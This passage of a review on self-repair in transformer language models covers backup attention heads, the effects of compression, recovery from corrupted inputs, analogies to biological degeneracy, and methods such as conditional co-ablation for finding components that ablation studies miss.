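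| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models ended with a better margin than before the damage, and the three larger ones lost more than half of the deficit. Most of the change comes between the 1.4B and 2.8B models, where the contribution of other heads falls from 0.754 to 0.093. Suppression release is large only in the smallest model.

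Gupta and colleagues explain the decline in release by proposing that smaller models need more suppression because their middle layers favour the right name too strongly. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of the margin, compared with 0.2, or about 5%, in the 12B model. The middle layers of the two largest models don't favour the right name too strongly on average, so there is less for the heads to suppress and less suppression to release. McDougall and colleagues had considered a similar purpose for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which reduces the model's overconfidence while most heads increase it.

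The hypothesis doesn't fully fit the models in between. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, yet they released almost no suppression in the second comparison. The overshoot also depends on how the lead is measured. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other words instead of with the other name, the average lead peaked at the last layer in every model. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns only suppression and does not explain the collapse in the other heads' contribution.

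Large models still have some protective responses. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads of the 12B model at their intact output, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. Some heads may respond helpfully and others harmfully, so that their effects largely cancel. One head supplied at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, but it took 34 heads to supply that share in the 12B model, which leaves more room for cancellation. Gupta and colleagues have not tested this explanation, and the 0.30 and 0.07 figures measure somewhat different things, because the 0.30 includes knock-on effects in later layers.

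#### Compression

Operators commonly damage working models by compressing them to save memory and computation. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, and four bits allow only 16 distinct values. Gupta and colleagues simulated quantisation on the retrieval heads alone. In one test on Pythia-410M, with deliberately crude rounding, ten quantised heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. The damaged heads were still running, so repair does not require a component to stop completely.

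With better rounding, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410 million parameters to 0.91 at 12 billion, though not steadily. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. An engineer who finds that four-bit weights barely hurt a small model therefore can't assume the same of a larger one.

Pruning, which removes parts, gave more mixed results. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of all heads but always kept the copy-suppression heads. When they chose selections that happened to remove many of the most important retrieval heads, repair was positive at every model size but shrank as the models grew. With random selections, repair stayed near zero and showed no consistent trend. Pruning on this scale also removes heads that might have done the repairing.

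All of these figures come from one task with a fixed set of sentence templates. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers on factual prompts, so size alone does not determine how much a model repairs. However, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tracked a single logit, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

### Recovery from damaged inputs

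Models often encounter damaged text in use, unlike missing heads, for example because of scanning errors or faulty speech transcription. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models cope with such text. They consider this related to repair after ablation but distinct from it. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers overwritten with zeros. The larger model still gave the right next number 95% of the time with a tenth of the numbers overwritten, 67% with three tenths, and 23% with half.

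In this case the model itself is intact, and it can recover because the input repeats itself, so it can often infer the rule from a few intact numbers. Garg and Beck traced the process by restoring the original internal values at chosen positions. In the first layer, restoring an overwritten position had about twenty times as much effect as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer the intact positions mattered more, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same broad shift when Garg and Beck replaced or misspelled words in questions.

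The recovery did not seem to depend on particular heads. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer of the larger model spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, accuracy with 30% of the numbers overwritten fell from 67% to 65%. This result is an average over the ten layers, so one layer could still matter a good deal.

The small models recovered without training on damaged sequences, which makes it a little more plausible that self-repair can also arise as a by-product. The parallel is loose, because both models trained with dropout and so had already been exposed to random internal damage, and the two kinds of recovery may share no mechanism. After further training on sequences with half the numbers overwritten, the larger model could lose 90% of the numbers before its accuracy fell to one half, up from 40%, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences.

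### Which kinds of repair count as degeneracy

Repair in the accounting sense requires only that the margin fall by less than the deficit, which can happen without a second way of doing the job. The review *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates degeneracy with a boat that has both sails and oars. Suppression release is more like a boat that loses a sail and stops dragging its anchor at the same moment. The boat slows down less than expected, but not because it has another means of propulsion.

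Paclet and Duprat's first condition for degeneracy is that several solutions produce the same behaviour. This condition alone excludes release, because a copy-suppression head that subtracts less has not found the right name or copied it to the output. It also excludes normalisation, which only magnifies what the remaining components have written.

The backup heads come closest to meeting both conditions. They meet the first because they copy the right name. The second requires a description of how each solution works inside, which researchers have only in part. In the intact model, some backup heads attend to both names or to the wrong one, unlike the name movers. McDougall and colleagues also found that the backups are mostly controlled by something other than the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, but they could not identify what it is.

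The evidence is weakest for the third condition, which requires a test in contexts for which nobody selected the solutions. The backup heads copy names on other text too, but the IOI experiments vary the names and sentence templates while keeping the task the same. A proper test would look for prompts on which name movers and backup heads produce different outputs. The differences in attention suggest that such prompts exist, for instance where a head that copies both names would not help. Until someone runs that comparison, degeneracy is a reasonable but unestablished description of the backup heads.

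#### Frozen weights and growing animals

The analogy with gene knockouts is also limited. A knockout animal develops without the gene, and its cells can adjust the activity of other genes as it does. An ablated model's weights are frozen, so any response has to come from machinery that was already in place. Ablation is closer to a knockdown, in which researchers reduce a gene's product but leave the gene intact.

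*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) gives a range of examples in which the two procedures have very different results. Knocking down the zebrafish gene *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* have no obvious defects, at least partly because they make more of certain related proteins. The knockdown treatment did little or no harm to the mutants, so toxicity cannot explain the difference. Similarly, mice that lack the gene *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, whereas mice that lack it only in their liver cells develop fatty livers. One explanation is that a compensating network forms while the animal develops, which cannot happen in an ablated model.

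Other compensation in animals depends on a feedback loop that exists before the loss. The protein RPL22 normally limits production of a closely related protein, and mice without RPL22 make more of that protein and build proteins normally. In several human and mouse tissues, losing the enzyme HDAC-1 raises the level of HDAC-2, whether researchers knock the gene out or knock it down. Backup heads in GPT-2 small look most like these cases, because the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name, and ablating the name movers removes that effect immediately.

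## What self-repair does to conclusions drawn from ablation

Because of self-repair, we can't safely conclude that a component doesn't matter just because removing it barely changes the output. This applies both to the component that normally does the job and to its backup.

Consider a model in which either of two parts is enough. Let $a$ be 1 while part A works and 0 once an experimenter removes it, let $b$ do the same for part B, and let the output be

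$$y = a + (1-a)\,b$$

A third part, C, has no influence on the output at all.

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Removing one part at a time gives the same result for all three, so B looks as irrelevant as C. Many importance scores rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a part's activity changed slightly. While A works, a small change in $b$ is multiplied by zero, so the gradient is zero for B as well as for C. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a version of this model to prove that if B and C are also equally active, no score based only on a part's own activity, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can distinguish them. The difference appears only after A is gone, when removing B destroys the output and removing C still does nothing.

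### Ablating each head twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that the paper introduces, makes this comparison for every candidate. The researcher first supplies a primary set $S$, the components already known to do the job. Let $z$ be the intact model's logits, with a subscript for whatever the researcher has removed. The method then measures the effect of ablating a candidate $u$ with the primary set present, and again with it removed:

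$$\delta_u = z - z_u \qquad\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S,u}$$

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The method reduces the list to a single size, $\mathcal{E}$, which is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. This step doesn't require knowing the right answer. Candidates are then ranked by growth:

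$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Subtracting $\delta_u$ from $\delta_{u|S}$ keeps a head that always matters from ranking high for that reason alone. The difference also captures every interaction between the candidate and the primary set, including those that appear only when several primary heads are missing. Testing the candidate against each primary head separately would take more runs and miss those interactions.

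The researchers tried the method on GPT-2 small with the IOI task, using the three name movers as the primary set. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and the table gives the losses in logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
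| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers leaves a margin of 2.29. Removing the backups as well brings the total loss to 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each of the eleven heads separately. About half the margin remains even then, so other heads also support the answer.

Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5). The best standard importance score from the intact model reached 0.665. To check that growth was not simply a response to damage, the researchers repeated the test with 16 wrong sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth in the network and for the harm their removal caused. With these sets, the AUC for identifying the backups was only about 0.40.

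However, the intact model contains some clues. A simpler measure, based on whether a head's output tends to be large when the name movers' outputs are large, reached 0.93. The argument from the toy model doesn't apply to this measure, because it compares heads with one another instead of scoring each alone. Part of its success came from favouring late layers, where all eight backups are. Among heads in the last three layers, it scored 0.776, against 0.909 for growth.

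A high rank doesn't prove that a head repairs anything, so the researchers also ran a freezing test. They removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when the researchers instead froze the eight heads with the most growth, only four of which were documented backups, and by 1.36 when they froze eight heads chosen by a gradient score, none of which was a documented backup. Freezing also blocks suppression release, which may account for some of these larger losses, so the test can show that a response matters but not what kind of response it is.

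The method also can't find the primary set itself, and mistakes in that set can make it less accurate. One name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74. Researchers have documented backup heads only for this one task in GPT-2 small, so tests elsewhere must use measured repair instead. The rank correlation between growth and the repair measured by freezing averaged only 0.123 across four kinds of head, including name movers, for which it was 0.204. It was 0.030 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

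In eight other models, the researchers removed the main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. Choosing the ten heads by a gradient score from the intact model did slightly more damage, 6.9 times as much as the random choice. The evidence for conditional ablation is therefore strong for the IOI backups, but much weaker for its use as a general way to find repair.

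### Many circuits for one behaviour

Overlapping parts also affect programs that search for circuits by discarding whatever seems unnecessary. In the toy model, a program that tests A first discards it because removing it makes no difference. B is then indispensable, so the program keeps it. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Both circuits work, and which one the researcher sees depends on the order of testing.

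*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied this problem with ACDC, a program that prunes the connections between components. ACDC replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. In the copying task used, the prompt gave six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the sixth.

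The researchers drew words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted a circuit three times, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits, all for a task with the same rule.

The circuits still differed. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference has nothing to do with word frequency. A difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words therefore doesn't show that the model uses two mechanisms.

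The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions. They call the misleading appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization". In a second task, subject–verb agreement, they again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred broadly.

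Transfer between whole circuits was less even. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the more frequent words, while circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored 71.7% on the less frequent words. The lower-frequency circuits were larger, which probably explains the gap.

In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A stricter core, limited to connections found in all five, kept 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The stricter core may perform worse because it excludes parts that can substitute for each other, like A and B in the toy model. If some circuits contain A and others contain B, neither belongs to the stricter core, even though every circuit needs one of them.

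#### Testing the connections themselves

The result depends on the strict test that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the program selected and sends corrupted signals through all the others. The more common source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a circuit includes the connection from head 1 to head 5, for example, a source-level test also keeps head 1's connections to all other heads. In the largest model, the strict core had an accuracy of about 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, so the looser test would have made a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

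Failing to find separate mechanisms means little unless the tests can detect them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, ablating the later attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating the later MLP layers impaired only recall. The circuits that the same search procedure found for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of one rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

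#### Degenerate circuits or degenerate models

Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing Edelman and Gally, call their finding "a form of circuit degeneracy". They consider three explanations: the search program may be unstable, several small circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, or the model itself may contain several independent pathways. They conclude that their data directly support the first two but are only consistent with the third.

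One of their results is evidence against the pathways being completely separate. When they removed a circuit's connections and left the rest of the model alone, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others. If there were a complete spare outside the circuit, the model should have kept copying. It seems more likely that the alternatives share essential connections and differ in the routes around them.

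The number of working circuits also depends on how much error the researcher accepts. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) examined a simulation of 4,604 fly neurons that produces a walking rhythm. An earlier study had reduced it to 148 neurons: the one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which relay signals between other neurons. When Mahdavi and colleagues allowed the rhythm score, which runs from 0 to 1, to drop by 0.05 on average, they found only this one sufficient set of about that size. When they allowed a drop of 0.10, they found at least three.

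In one of the alternatives, neuron 86 replaces interneuron 1167. Removing 1167 from the published circuit lowers the score by 0.912, but by only 0.078 when neuron 86 is present. So 1167 is indispensable in the published circuit largely because pruning has already removed its substitute. The substitute is imperfect, so it counts as a second solution only under the looser standard. This will often be the case with degenerate parts, because different structures rarely do a job equally well.

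### What joint damage can prove

As with the fly proteins, greater damage from removing two parts together doesn't prove that either is a backup for the other. Suppose a model's margin is 3, two heads each contribute 2 to it, and neither changes its output when the other is removed. Removing one head leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both leaves −1, so it answers wrongly. Measured by accuracy, each head looks dispensable and the pair looks essential, although no backup exists. Measuring the margin avoids this mistake, because removing both heads lowers it by 4, exactly the sum of the separate losses.

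Joint damage can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a language model that can run up to twelve of its layers twice in succession, which adds computation without adding layers. They removed the output of the second run from various groups of layers and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The joint damage was 15% to 33% of the sum for three adjacent layers and about equal to the sum for three layers spaced apart.

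Zhang and colleagues warn that this ratio alone doesn't establish the Hydra effect, since they did not measure how later layers responded to the removal. Parts that depend on one another can produce the same pattern without repair. In the fly simulation, Mahdavi and colleagues found that removing either of two particular interneurons destroyed the rhythm. Removing both could do little further harm, so the joint damage was far below the sum of the damage from each removal alone.

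Such interactions affect even experiments on a single component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026), who studied activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt. They showed that the effect measured for one component can include its interactions with others. The result of an ablation therefore reflects both the removed component and the others working at the time.

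### Using ablation with care

A search based on ablation can still find parts that matter, even if it misses others that could replace them. Repair is usually partial, as in the larger Pythia models, and importance seems to be concentrated in relatively few parts. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B contained on average 2.8% of the model's connections and recovered at least 80% of its accuracy, and each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same size.

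This defence works better for whole circuits than for single heads. In GPT-2 small, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to a margin of 2.57, yet the reductions from removing each one separately add up to only 0.30. A researcher who compares each component's direct effect with its total effect will notice the discrepancy. Conditional ablation can then help to find what made up the difference, and it takes little compute. A complete scan of the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes on one GPU.

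The direction of the experiment also matters, because noising and denoising can each reveal an arrangement of parts that the other misses. Noising is a form of ablation that replaces a part's normal output with its output on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one part's normal output.

| Arrangement | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | No change | Output recovers |
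| Both parts are needed | Output fails | No change |

According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Chen and colleagues combined the two in 2025 to recover alternative paths that standard circuit searches leave out. Denoising can still miss a backup that writes almost nothing until the main part fails, because the normal run contains almost none of its output to restore. Researchers have to remove the main part first to find such a backup.

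For automated searches, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit under the other conditions. This requires a lot of compute, and their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. If two of three extractions happen to keep B and the third keeps A, a majority vote drops A even though it works just as well. Repeated extraction gives a more reliable circuit, but not a full list of the parts that could do the job.

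Self-repair poses the greatest risk to claims that a model has lost an ability. *Conditional Co-Ablation* warns that an ablation may appear to remove a behaviour that the model can still produce by another route. Before claiming that an ability is gone, researchers should look for components that became more important after the first ablation, ablate those as well, and test the model on prompts that were not used to choose what to ablate.
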